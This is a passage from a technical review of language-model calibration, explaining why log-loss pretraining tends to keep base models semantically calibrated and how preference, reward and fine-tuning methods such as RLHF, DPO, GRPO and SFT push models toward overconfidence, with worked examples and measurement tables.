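Kalai and colleagues apply their argument to any class of models "powerful enough to approximate such simple rescaling". It is not obvious whether a language model can do this, because it sets only the probability of the next token and has no list of complete answers whose probabilities it could adjust.

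### Correcting a meaning one token at a time

Nakkiran and colleagues work out what the tilt requires at each token. Let s be the part of the answer that the model has already written, and v a possible next token. Write g(v) for the probability, under the original model, that the answer will end up in the top class if v comes next. The tilt gives a weight of exp(τ) to every completion that ends in the top class and a weight of 1 to every other completion. The average weight of the completions that follow v is therefore g(v) · exp(τ) + 1 − g(v), and the tilted probability of v is

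p_τ(v | x, s) ∝ p(v | x, s) · [g(v) · exp(τ) + 1 − g(v)].

The model then rescales these values so that they add up to 1 over all possible next tokens.

Suppose an answer can begin in two ways, with "It's" (probability 2/3) or "Maybe" (probability 1/3). After "It's", the model goes on to give its top answer 95% of the time, and after "Maybe" only 20% of the time. The top class has a mass of 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.20 = 0.70. To bring this down to 0.60, the model needs exp(τ) = 9/14 again:

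| First token | Original probability | g | Multiplier | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's" | 0.667 | 0.95 | 0.661 | 0.587 |
| "Maybe" | 0.333 | 0.20 | 0.929 | 0.413 |

Changing only the first token's probabilities lowers the probability of the top class to 0.64. The rest of the correction comes from applying the same rule to later tokens, which lowers the probability of the top class from 0.95 to 0.924 after "It's" and from 0.20 to 0.138 after "Maybe". The total probability of the top class is then 0.587 × 0.924 + 0.413 × 0.138 = 0.60.

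The right adjustment to "It's" or "Maybe" depends on the answers likely to follow, even though neither word names an answer. The model also needs its overall confidence before it starts answering, because that determines the size of the tilt. Theorem 10 states that if these quantities are available, a small circuit added to the model can compute the corrected token probabilities. The theorem concerns what a network can represent, and does not show that training would find the circuit or that the model can compute g.

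Computing g is easy late in an answer. Once the model has written "It's Canberra", the probability of ending in the Canberra class is close to 1. Before the first token, the model has to compute g from the question alone. If 70% of its answers to a question would name Canberra, it has to predict that 70%, which doesn't require knowing whether Canberra is correct.

This leads Nakkiran and colleagues to their main prediction, Claim 11. A language model trained with log loss on questions of a given kind will be semantically calibrated on them if it can easily learn, for example with a small amount of additional training, to predict from the question alone how its own answers will be distributed over meanings. A model can plausibly meet this condition for short factual answers. This is much less plausible when it writes out a chain of thought, because the final answer then depends on reasoning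 it hasn't written yet.

Claim 11, which Nakkiran and colleagues describe as a heuristic, simplifies Theorem 10 in two ways. The theorem uses the value of g after every prefix, while the claim covers only the start of the answer, which is probably the hardest point. The theorem also requires only the probability of the top class, while the claim requires the whole distribution. A model that predicted its top answer well and its rarer ones badly would fail the condition in Claim 11 even though it could make the correction.

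### Testing whether models can predict their own answers

To test the claim, Nakkiran and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers and checked whether the models that did this well were also well calibrated. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They set the rank to 8, a low value that limits how much the added weights can change the model.

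The researchers sampled 50 responses from a base model to each GSM8K question and reduced each response to its final answer. They then trained the adapter to produce these answers immediately after the question. If the original model answered "72" in 35 of the 50 samples, the adapted model should learn to give "72" a probability of about 0.7, whether or not 72 is correct. For responses with a chain of thought, the adapter has to predict the final answer without generating the reasoning first.

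They held out 2,000 questions and measured how far the adapter's predictions were from the original model's distribution. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

gap = E[−ln q(B(x, z) | x)] − E[SE(x)],

where q is the adapter's distribution, z is a response from the original model and SE is that model's semantic entropy. No predictor can have an expected log loss below the entropy of what it predicts, so the gap is zero for a perfect adapter.

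The experiment tested Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, each answering in one word, a full sentence or a chain of thought. Among these 15 combinations of model and answer style, those with a small prediction gap also had a small calibration error. Both were high for chains of thought and for the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences, which is the exception noted earlier among otherwise well-calibrated base models.

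The agreement between calibration error and the prediction gap is informative because only calibration error requires comparing the model's answers with the correct ones. In principle, one could therefore use the prediction gap to predict whether a base model will be calibrated on questions that nobody has answered yet.

But 15 points from one model family and one dataset are not much evidence. Most of the high values come from chain-of-thought answers, which differ from direct answers in many ways besides predictability, such as being much longer and usually more accurate. Any of these differences could explain the correlation. The smallest model's one-word and sentence answers are a better comparison, because they answer the same questions without a chain of thought. The model's predictions and calibration were both worse with sentences, as the theory implies, but this is a single case.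 A stronger test would keep the answer style fixed and vary how predictable the answers are, perhaps by using problems that need different numbers of steps.

### The assumption about pretraining

Theorem 7 shows that a model is calibrated if no tilt can lower its loss, and Theorem 10 shows that the tilts are simple if the model can predict its own answers. The argument also requires pretraining to find every simple improvement, which neither theorem shows. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore assume that if light fine-tuning could easily teach a pretrained model a family of changes, none of those changes would lower its pretraining loss.

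Minimizing log loss does not make every kind of model calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probability that a label is 1 rather than 0. Half of their examples have label 0 and a value of x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have label 1 and a value of x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. An S-shaped curve cannot match these steps, and the one with the lowest log loss is badly calibrated. Predicting 0.5 everywhere would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

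A deep network is more flexible because a few extra layers can correct its output. Błasiok and colleagues argue that if such a correction noticeably lowered the test loss, developers would already have added the layers, or ordinary training would have found the correction without them. They consider this plausible for the best current networks but don't prove it.

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a proof. It studies networks that predict a yes-or-no label. If a smaller network with k nodes could pick out a group of cases on which the predictions are systematically wrong, attaching it to the predictor would lower the loss while adding only a few more nodes. But the lowest achievable squared loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with network size, so it can drop sharply at only a limited number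 of sizes. At all other sizes, the network with the lowest loss has no large systematic errors that a network with k nodes could find. With k = 100 and errors above 0.1, at most 10,200 sizes are exceptions, which is few if networks can have billions of nodes. However, the theorem assumes that the best network of a given size has been found, and the paper cautions that it does not cover the algorithms people use for training.

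*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a related result for text generation by recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformers behind current language models. The proof uses "distinguishers", small networks that take a passage and the next k tokens as input and classify the continuation as real or generated. If a distinguisher has any success, using it to reweight the model's output exponentially, much as in a tilt, lowers the log loss. Minimizing next-token loss at a suitable model size therefore produces a model whose output no distinguisher below a certain size can tell from the training text, except by a small margin ε.

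A distinguisher could detect semantic overconfidence. For example, it could output 1 whenever the model's confidence is 70% and the continuation falls in the model's top class. On questions with that confidence, this would happen for 70% of generated answers but only 60% of real ones. The distinguisher, a small network, would have to predict the larger model's top answer and confidence from the question. This requirement is very similar to Claim 11, which suggests that the condition is not specific to Nakkiran and colleagues' proof.

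The guarantee is weak for rare questions because Cao and Vempala average over all positions in the training text. If such questions come up at one position in a thousand, overconfidence of ten percentage points on them gives the distinguisher an advantage of only 0.0001. The model size that the theorem requires to rule out an advantage of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴, so ruling out one this small could take an enormous network.

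There is also evidence that pretraining misses some improvements. Cao and colleagues found that the text base models write becomes too random as it gets longer. They prove that one can correct this without raising the log loss by adjusting each token's probability according to how uncertain the rest of the text would be after it. This correction also requires looking ahead. Their theorem implies that, with perfect predictions of that future uncertainty, a miscalibrated model could even lower its log loss, so pretraining has left a gain unused. Perhaps the models cannot easily predict how uncertain their later text will be. Cao and colleagues don't expect that prediction to be particularly complex, and if they are right, the assumption about pretraining fails for long texts. They leave open how accurate a large network's predictions could be.

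### Why image classifiers are less consistent

Image classifiers also usually train on log loss, yet some are severely overconfident. The reason may be that calibration depends on the loss on new data, while training lowers the loss on the training data. Błasiok and colleagues note that developers trained an earlier generation of classifiers on small datasets until the classifiers fitted every example. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, it can always lower the training loss by becoming more confident. If it is right on 90% of new images, raising its confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the expected loss on those images from 0.33 to 0.47 nats, even though the training loss falls.

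Language models see so much text in pretraining that the training loss and the loss on new text are nearly the same. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while developers of image classifiers care mainly about the error rate, which can keep falling while the held-out loss gets worse. This would explain why the base models in their study are so consistently calibrated. It also implies that a base model trained for many passes over a small body of text should become overconfident, which could be tested with fairly little compute.

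### Other questions and other answers

The argument predicts calibration only on average over a model's training data, so errors on different datasets could cancel out. Nakkiran and colleagues extend Theorem 7 to rule this out. A model is calibrated on each of two datasets exactly when no tilt lowers its loss, including tilts that depend on which dataset the question comes from. If the model can easily tell the datasets apart, as it can with trivia and math problems, and can also easily predict its own answers, the mechanism predicts calibration on both.

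The same reasoning should apply to topics within a dataset. A model can surely recognize whether a question is about history or sport, so it should be calibrated on each. The prediction gets weaker for rare topics, because correcting errors on them hardly reduces the average loss. If a topic makes up a millionth of the training text, even a large error on it adds very little to that average.

The argument does not extend to full calibration, which requires the masses of all the meaning classes to be right at once. The mathematics of the loss and the rule for correcting tokens still hold, but the corrections are no longer easy to learn. A correction for the top class depends only on the confidence, so if confidences are rounded to steps of 0.05, about 20 values describe it. A correction for full calibration can depend on the entire list of masses. With only five classes and the same rounding,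 there are 10,626 possible lists, each with its own set of adjustments. Open-ended questions can have far more than five classes, and no realistic amount of data would be enough to learn all the adjustments.

The argument might well cover properties between these two, such as calibration of second-place answers like Sydney in the earlier example. A correction for second-place answers also depends on a single number, so it should be about as easy to learn as one for top answers. If the mechanism is right, second-place answers with a mass of 30% should be correct about 30% of the time in base models. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their results to extend to some intermediate properties but leave them to future work. Their existing 50 samples per question should be enough to check calibration of second-place answers.

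## Why preference and reward training move answers away from calibration

Suppose a base model is calibrated on a set of questions that each have two plausible answers, and it gives the more likely answer a probability of 70%. If it samples one answer per question, it is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but it would be right 70% of the time if it always gave the more likely answer. Training that rewards correct answers therefore pushes the model towards certainty, even if it learns nothing new about the questions.

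Let p be the probability of the likelier answer. The expected reward, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,

which rises in a straight line up to p = 1. Expected log loss is lowest at p = 0.7, so pretraining has a reason to stop there, and a correctness reward does not.

Reward training can push a model to always give the same answer, even when that answer has only a slight advantage over another. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses that people prefer 51% and 49% of the time. If the reward reflects this preference and nothing else restrains the model, it maximizes its reward by giving the first response every time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen,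 who might have appendicitis or a kidney stone. A doctor would want to consider both, but a model rewarded for naming the correct diagnosis does best by always naming the likelier one.

### The optimum under a penalty

Developers usually restrain the model with a penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint. Training then maximizes

E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where R(y) is the reward for answer y, π₀ and π are the answer distributions before and after training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

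The optimum for a single question follows from a short calculation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. Add a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

R(y) − β · [ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is an exponential tilt, like the corrections in the argument about pretraining. There, the gap between confidence and accuracy determined the tilt, so a calibrated model needed none. Here the reward and β determine it, and a calibrated model gets tilted too.

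If the reward depends only on what an answer means, the tilt multiplies the probability of every wording of that answer by the same factor, so the formula also holds for cluster masses. In the two-answer example, one answer to each question has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. But if the model cannot distinguish the questions, it must use the same answer distribution for all of them, so the tilt depends on the average reward, which is 0.7 for the likelier answer and 0.3 for the other. The tilt then multiplies the odds of the likelier answer by exp(0.4/β). At β = 1, the odds rise from 2.33 to 3.48, and the cluster mass rises from 0.70 to 0.78. At β = 0.1, the cluster mass reaches 0.99.

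The likelier answer is still right 70% of the time, so the model is now overconfident by 8 percentage points at β = 1 and 29 at β = 0.1. Yet the accuracy of a single sampled answer rises from 58% to 61% at β = 1 and to almost 70% at β = 0.1. A developer who measured only this accuracy would see an improvement of up to 12 points, but all of it comes from sharpening, which shifts probability towards answers that were already likely.

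Sharpening happens here because the model starts out calibrated, so its more likely answers are right more often and receive more reward on average. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if two answers receive the same reward, the tilt leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. When the rewards differ, the tilt multiplies that ratio by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference. With a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues mention as an example of a low setting, a difference of 0.01 in average reward multiplies the ratio by about 22,000.

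These figures are illustrative and assume exactly two answers, a model that starts out perfectly calibrated, questions that the model cannot tell apart, and training that reaches the optimum.

### Preferences between two answers

The reward model in RLHF usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

If they prefer the first answer 70% of the time, the gap in reward is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The tilt multiplies the odds by exp(0.85/β), which equals (7/3)^(1/β). If the starting model also gives the first answer 70%, the new odds are

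(7/3) · (7/3)^(1/β) = (7/3)^(1 + 1/β).

The probability of the first answer becomes 0.84 at β = 1 and 0.9999 at β = 0.1. Lowering the sampling temperature also raises the odds to a power when the choice is between two single-token answers. At β = 1, the effect is the same as halving the temperature.

The table applies both formulas to other starting points. In each row, the starting confidence equals the accuracy of the top answer. In the last two columns, it also equals the share of people who prefer that answer.

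| Starting confidence | Correctness reward, β = 1 | Correctness reward, β = 0.1 | Preferences, β = 1 | Preferences, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.9999 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | >0.9999 | 0.99 | >0.9999 |

Xiao, Li and colleagues point out that this distortion remains even if the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly. At β = 1, the trained model matches a 70% preference between two responses only if the starting model gave each one 50%. Any other starting split shifts the result away from 70%. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the starting model gives one response almost all the probability, and the minority preference disappears from the trained model's answers.

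They sampled pairs of responses from two language models and found that the starting model's relative probabilities for the two responses were often close to 0 or 1. They suspect that differences in length cause this, since a long response has a much lower probability than a short one. The result makes collapse between individual strings plausible, but it is weaker evidence of collapse between meanings, because the probability of a meaning class is the sum of the probabilities of its short and long wordings.

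Matching people's preferences would not guarantee calibration either. Seventy percent of people may prefer an answer because it is clearly written, even if such answers are right only 40% of the time.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, extend the idea of preference collapse to multiple-choice questions. They argue that a model trained on a preferred and a rejected response tends to favour the preferred one more strongly than people do, and that this tendency carries over to new comparisons. When choosing between the letters A to D, the model then puts most of its probability on one option, whether or not it is correct. The carry-over is a hypothesis about how networks generalize and doesn't follow from the formulas above.

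### How GRPO departs from the formula

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which was used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, is a common algorithm for RLVR. It samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

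Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out where this process settles. The way GRPO estimates the penalty effectively reverses the direction of the divergence, so the result is not an exponential tilt. It is

π(y) = π₀(y) / (1 − A(y)/β),

where A(y) is the expected normalized reward of answer y minus the average over the model's answers. For groups of two responses, their solution for two-answer questions gives 0.77 at β = 1 and 0.94 at β = 0.1 in the 70/30 example. Both are slightly less extreme than the tilt. At 0.04, which they cite as the default in a widely used software library, it gives 0.97.

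Larger groups sharpen the answer distribution more. If each answer has a fixed reward and the group is very large, the better answer ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), or 0.99 at β = 0.1, however unlikely it was at first. The size of the reward gap doesn't matter, because dividing by the standard deviation removes it. The division also weakens the penalty relative to the reward as training proceeds, because rewards vary less once most responses agree, which makes the standard deviation smaller.

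The same division can make models miscalibrated even under a reward that would otherwise calibrate them. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no event. The reward was the log of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is a strictly proper scoring rule. On simulated data, the calibration error was 0.24 with ordinary GRPO and 0.002 without the division. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms produced errors of 0.005 or less.

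For example, suppose a group has two responses, which state probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 for an event that happens 70% of the time. When the event happens, the 0.9 response's reward is 0.25 higher than the other's, and when it doesn't, its reward is 1.10 lower. On average, 0.7 gets the higher reward. But dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size. The 0.9 response is then ahead 70% of the time and behind by the same amount the other 30%, so training favours it. *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that with other patterns of rewards, the division can instead flatten the distribution or shift probability between outcomes. These results are about stated probabilities, not cluster masses, but they show that calibration can depend on the algorithm as well as the reward.

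Some recent training recipes omit the penalty (Dymetman, 2026, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*). The 70/30 example then has no interior optimum, and the outcome depends on when training stops. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that under idealized learning, the log ratio of two answers' probabilities changes at a rate proportional to their difference in reward, so training longer has much the same effect as lowering β.

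### Collapse onto one answer or one wording

Much of the theory about "mode collapse" concerns the variety of outputs, not calibration. Dymetman studies rewards of 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one. As β approaches 0, the tilt approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with all invalid outputs removed and the proportions between the valid ones unchanged. If a network could reach the filtered model on every question with one correct meaning, its confidence and accuracy would both be 1, so it would be perfectly calibrated. The overconfidence in the 70/30 example arises because the model cannot tell which answers are valid.

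Real networks can usually only approximate the filtered model, and Dymetman argues that a small β then favours validity over variety. His toy example has five outputs, three of them valid. One candidate distribution puts 93% of its probability on valid outputs and keeps nearly the same proportions as the filtered model. Another puts 98% on valid outputs, but 88% on a single one. The second scores higher for any β below about 0.06.

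Such a collapse changes semantic confidence, and so can affect calibration, only when it moves probability between meanings. If a model used to solve a math problem in three ways and now uses only one, its solutions are less varied, but the cluster mass of the final answer can stay the same.

The direction of the divergence may also contribute to overconfidence, but it is not the only cause. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes SFT as minimizing a forward divergence, which penalizes the model for missing any part of the target distribution. Reinforcement learning minimizes a reverse divergence, which lets a model concentrate on some high-reward answers and neglect others. This difference may matter when the network cannot reach its target. But the 0.78 and 0.99 calculated above come from the target itself, so a network that matched it perfectly would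 still be overconfident. GX-Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards matter more than the direction.

### What DPO fits

In theory, DPO reaches the same optimum as penalized RLHF. Rearranging the tilt formula expresses the difference in reward between two responses as β times the change in their log odds since the start of training. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss for a preferred response w and a rejected response l:

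−ln σ( β · ln[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β · ln[π(l)/π₀(l)] ),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

The DPO loss is a log loss, and it calibrates the probability that people will prefer one response to another. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) stress in *Know When You're Wrong* that this differs from the model's probability of giving an answer. If many people compare the same two answers and 70% prefer the first, the loss is lowest when the model's odds of giving the first rather than the second have grown by a factor of (7/3)^(1/β). In the example, this again leads to probabilities of 0.84 and 0.9999. A DPO model can therefore predict preferences perfectly and still be badly overconfident in its answers.

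Most preference datasets contain each pair only once, with a single verdict. The loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap between the responses widens, however wide the gap becomes, so only early stopping or conflicting pressure from other examples keeps it from growing. At β = 0.1, predicting the verdict with 90% probability requires the odds between the two responses to change by a factor of 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion. For long responses, part of this change can come from wording, because small shifts at many tokens multiply. The loss also depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so it doesn't determine how much probability goes to answers outside the pair.

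### Why supervised fine-tuning can also do harm

SFT uses the same log loss as pretraining, so the argument for calibration still applies to the distribution of its training examples. Xie and colleagues note the condition that the data must be representative of the task. Training on a dataset of mostly coding and polite conversation does little to keep confidence in trivia answers calibrated as the weights change.

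*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) offers a more technical explanation for the loss of calibration. It uses an upper bound on calibration error for new kinds of data. This bound gets larger as a network's internal features become more redundant, and earlier work found that fine-tuning makes these features less diverse. However, a larger bound allows a larger error but doesn't show that one will occur. The bound also assumes that every pair of features follows a Gaussian distribution.

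SFT datasets are far smaller than pretraining corpora, and developers often train on them several times. This creates another risk, because a model that has memorized the examples can become overconfident for the same reason as the image classifiers discussed earlier.

Memorization may be especially harmful to calibration when the examples contain answers the model had not already learned. Suppose an example states an obscure person's birthday. Before training, a calibrated model spreads its probability over many dates. After a few passes, it gives the correct date with near certainty, but it may also have learned to name one date confidently for other obscure people whose birthdays it has not learned. With a single pass over enough varied examples, log loss would discourage this, because confident answers about new people would usually be wrong and incur a high loss.

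Selecting correct answers for training can cause overconfidence even without memorization. Developers often create SFT examples by sampling a model's own responses and keeping only the correct ones, as Xie and colleagues do for math and trivia. Suppose the model from the 70/30 example answers 1,000 questions once each. It gives the likelier answer correctly on 490 of them and the less likely answer correctly on 90. The likelier answer is correct in 84% of the 580 examples that remain. A model that minimizes log loss on these examples will have a confidence of 0.84, the same as with the preference reward at β = 1. It is calibrated on the filtered questions but overconfident by 14 points on the original set. Sampling until every question has one correct response would avoid this, because the hard questions would stay in the data.

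### When reward training need not harm calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues say that they have no reason to expect models to be calibrated after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, but that their theory does not rule out calibration.

The penalized objective itself is compatible with calibration. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward whose optimum is exactly the true distribution. The reward is positive for outputs that the starting model gives too little probability and negative for those it gives too much. For example, if the starting model gives an answer 80% probability when it should give 70%, rewards of ln(0.7/0.8) for that answer and ln(0.3/0.2) for the alternative restore 70% at β = 1. Calculating this reward requires knowing the right probabilities, but developers can build calibration into a reward in more practical ways.

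An ordinary correctness reward can also improve calibration if the starting model is underconfident. Suppose, again with two possible answers, that a model gives its top answer a probability of 60% but is right 75% of the time. The average rewards are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the tilt at β = 1 raises confidence to 71%, closer to the true 75%. At β = 0.1, confidence overshoots to more than 99%.

Reward training can also make a model more accurate, which the 70/30 example excludes by assumption. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared two rewards for math problems, one for matching the correct answer and one for matching the most common answer in the group. On any single question, the majority reward can only make the most common answer more common. Yet on new problems where the majority answer was wrong, the majority answer became right about three times as often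 as it would have from repeated sampling alone.

Wilson and colleagues attribute this to all questions sharing the same network weights. In a large batch, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question comes from that question, and the rest comes from the others. Errors specific to one question mostly cancel out, while changes that help on many questions add up. They expect the majority reward to fail where errors share a direction, as with widespread misconceptions. Training on correct answers still produced better majority answers in the end, so the verified reward had an effect beyond sharpening.

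Higher accuracy also limits how overconfident a model can be, because average confidence can exceed accuracy by no more than the error rate. If training raised the model's average confidence to 99%, the model would be overconfident by 29 points if its accuracy stayed at 70%, but by only 9 points if training also raised its accuracy to 90%.

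## What measurements show after instruction, preference and reward training

In theory, preference and reward training can make a model overconfident, but only measurements can show how often this happens and how severe it is. Nakkiran and colleagues provide the most direct evidence because they tested about 35 tuned models and their base models on the same questions, grouping answers by meaning in the same way. Most other studies measure confidence differently, and some start from a model that had already been post-trained.

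### Tuned models on the semantic measure

Many of the tuned models are miscalibrated, usually because they are overconfident. The change can be very large, as the smoothed calibration errors of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 show:

| Model | One word, base | One word, tuned | Sentence, base | Sentence, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.941 | 0.017 | 0.490 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.947 | 0.031 | 0.507 |
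| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.951 | 0.024 | 0.504 |

For an overconfident model, an error of 0.94 means that nearly all samples agree on an answer, but that answer is right on at most 6% of the questions. An error this large may be partly due to a measurement problem. Tuned Qwen3 models can open a reply with a marker for the start of their reasoning. The rule for one-word math answers keeps any response with a short first line, so it could have counted this marker as the answer in every sample. This is only a guess, and Nakkiran and colleagues don't report such a problem, but the one-word figures are a poor guide to the damage from post-training. Errors are still about 0.5 in the sentence style, which does not use that rule.

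Other tuned models do better. For Mistral-Large-Instruct, the errors on the same dataset lie between 0.19 and 0.31 across three answer styles.

Among the overconfident models, Nakkiran and colleagues see little correlation between accuracy and calibration error, beyond the limit that accuracy itself places on overconfidence.

We cannot tell from these comparisons which part of post-training reduces calibration, because a released "instruct" model has been through all of its developer's post-training steps. The prompts also differ. The base model is given five solved examples as plain text, while the tuned model is given them in its chat template (the markup that separates a user's messages from the assistant's), along with instructions about the format.

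Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 with two descendants from the Zephyr project, one trained with only SFT and the other with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were both better calibrated. This fits the prediction that log loss preserves calibration better than a preference loss does. But the evidence comes from a single lineage, and the DPO step added new training data as well as a new loss. The study also includes SFT and DPO versions of the larger Mixtral model, but it presents the step-by-step comparison only for Mistral-7B.

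The study's summaries of this evidence differ. According to the preprint's abstract, "RL instruction-tuning" systematically breaks calibration. In the abstract of the conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues blame "instruction-tuning procedures" instead. In the body of the paper, they write only that post-training "can" break calibration, and the data support this weaker wording. "Instruction-tuning procedures" would include SFT, which did comparatively little harm in the Mistral lineage. "RL instruction-tuning" doesn't fit well either, because the only training step the study examines separately and finds harmful is DPO, which uses no reinforcement learning in the usual sense. "Systematically" is too strong because many of the tuned configurations, but not all, are miscalibrated.

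### Early results on multiple-choice questions

The idea that post-training harms calibration came from multiple-choice tests, where confidence is the probability of an option letter, before anyone had measured calibration on meaning classes. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that their pretrained models became overconfident on such tests after RLHF. Setting the sampling temperature to 2.5 after training, the same value for every test, largely restored calibration.

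A temperature of 2.5 raises each option's probability to the power 0.4 and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With two options, a probability of 99% becomes 86%. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The success of this correction suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated the differences between the options and preserved the information about which answers were doubtful. In the idealized calculation for preference training, a penalty strength β of 2/3 raises the odds between two answers to the power 2.5, and a temperature of 2.5 would exactly reverse that change.

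OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known example. On a subset of MMLU exam questions, ECE was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the post-trained model. The report compares only the models before and after post-training, so it does not show whether SFT or reinforcement learning caused the increase.

In both of these studies the comparison begins with a true base model, but neither result shows what happens to cluster mass.

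### Separating the training from the chat template

Tuned models normally run inside a chat template, which base models don't use, so the template could cause some of the miscalibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this on six pairs of base and tuned models, covering two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They ran each tuned model on MMLU twice, once with its template and once with the plain prompt given to the base model.

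They measured confidence in four ways. One was the probability of the option letter. For the other three, they presented each of the four options in turn and asked the model whether it was correct. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to the token "true" in reply. The remaining two are verbalized confidences, a percentage and a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Averaging their ECE figures over the six pairs gives:

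| Confidence measure | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Most of the increase in calibration error remains when the template is removed. On option letters, tuning added 0.13 to the average error and the template added less than 0.03. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, so the extra error does not come from the models answering less accurately. The increase varies greatly between models. With the plain prompt, the error on option letters rose by 0.02 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and by 0.32 for the smaller Gemma model.

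The template's effect is less consistent than the averages suggest, since it lowered the P(True) error for three of the six tuned models. Every tuned model, however, had a larger error than its base model on all four measures, with or without the template.

The rows of the table are not comparable. The three measures that elicit a judgment cover all four options, three of which are wrong. A model that expressed 90% confidence in every option would therefore have an error of 0.65, even if it was excellent at picking the right one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say their option-letter scores also cover all four options, but some are too high for that and are consistent with covering only the top option.

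They also found what they call an ownership bias. Tuned models express more confidence in an answer that appears in the assistant's part of the conversation than in the same answer in the user's part. The difference averaged 16 percentage points for P(True) and 27 for stated phrases. The researchers had inserted each answer themselves, so its position alone was enough to produce the difference. Moving the answer into the user's message lowered the average ECE by 0.10 for P(True) and by 0.26 for phrases, with no further training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with ECE differences of 0.08 to 0.11. Moving the answer can improve a model's judgments about answers, but it cannot change a cluster mass, which is computed by counting answers rather than by asking the model to judge them.

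Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the "post-training algorithm" is the root of the problem. Their design separates the effect of the trained weights from that of the template, but the released models differ from their base versions in data, losses and number of training stages. The results therefore suggest that post-training as a whole is responsible, but they cannot isolate the effect of the algorithm.

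### Three training methods on the same tasks

Xie and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the training method. They trained copies of one model with SFT, GRPO and DPO for 1,600 steps each, using 35,000 examples drawn from the same tasks. The starting checkpoint, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, had already gone through post-training. They once call it a "pre-trained checkpoint", but it is not a base model in the sense used here. The experiment therefore shows what each method does to an already overconfident model, not how a calibrated base model loses its calibration.

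For four classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label, rescaled so that the labels' probabilities sum to 1. For math and trivia questions, the model first gave an answer and then judged whether it was correct. Confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the total for "Yes" and "No". These are the averages over all seven tests:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
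|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

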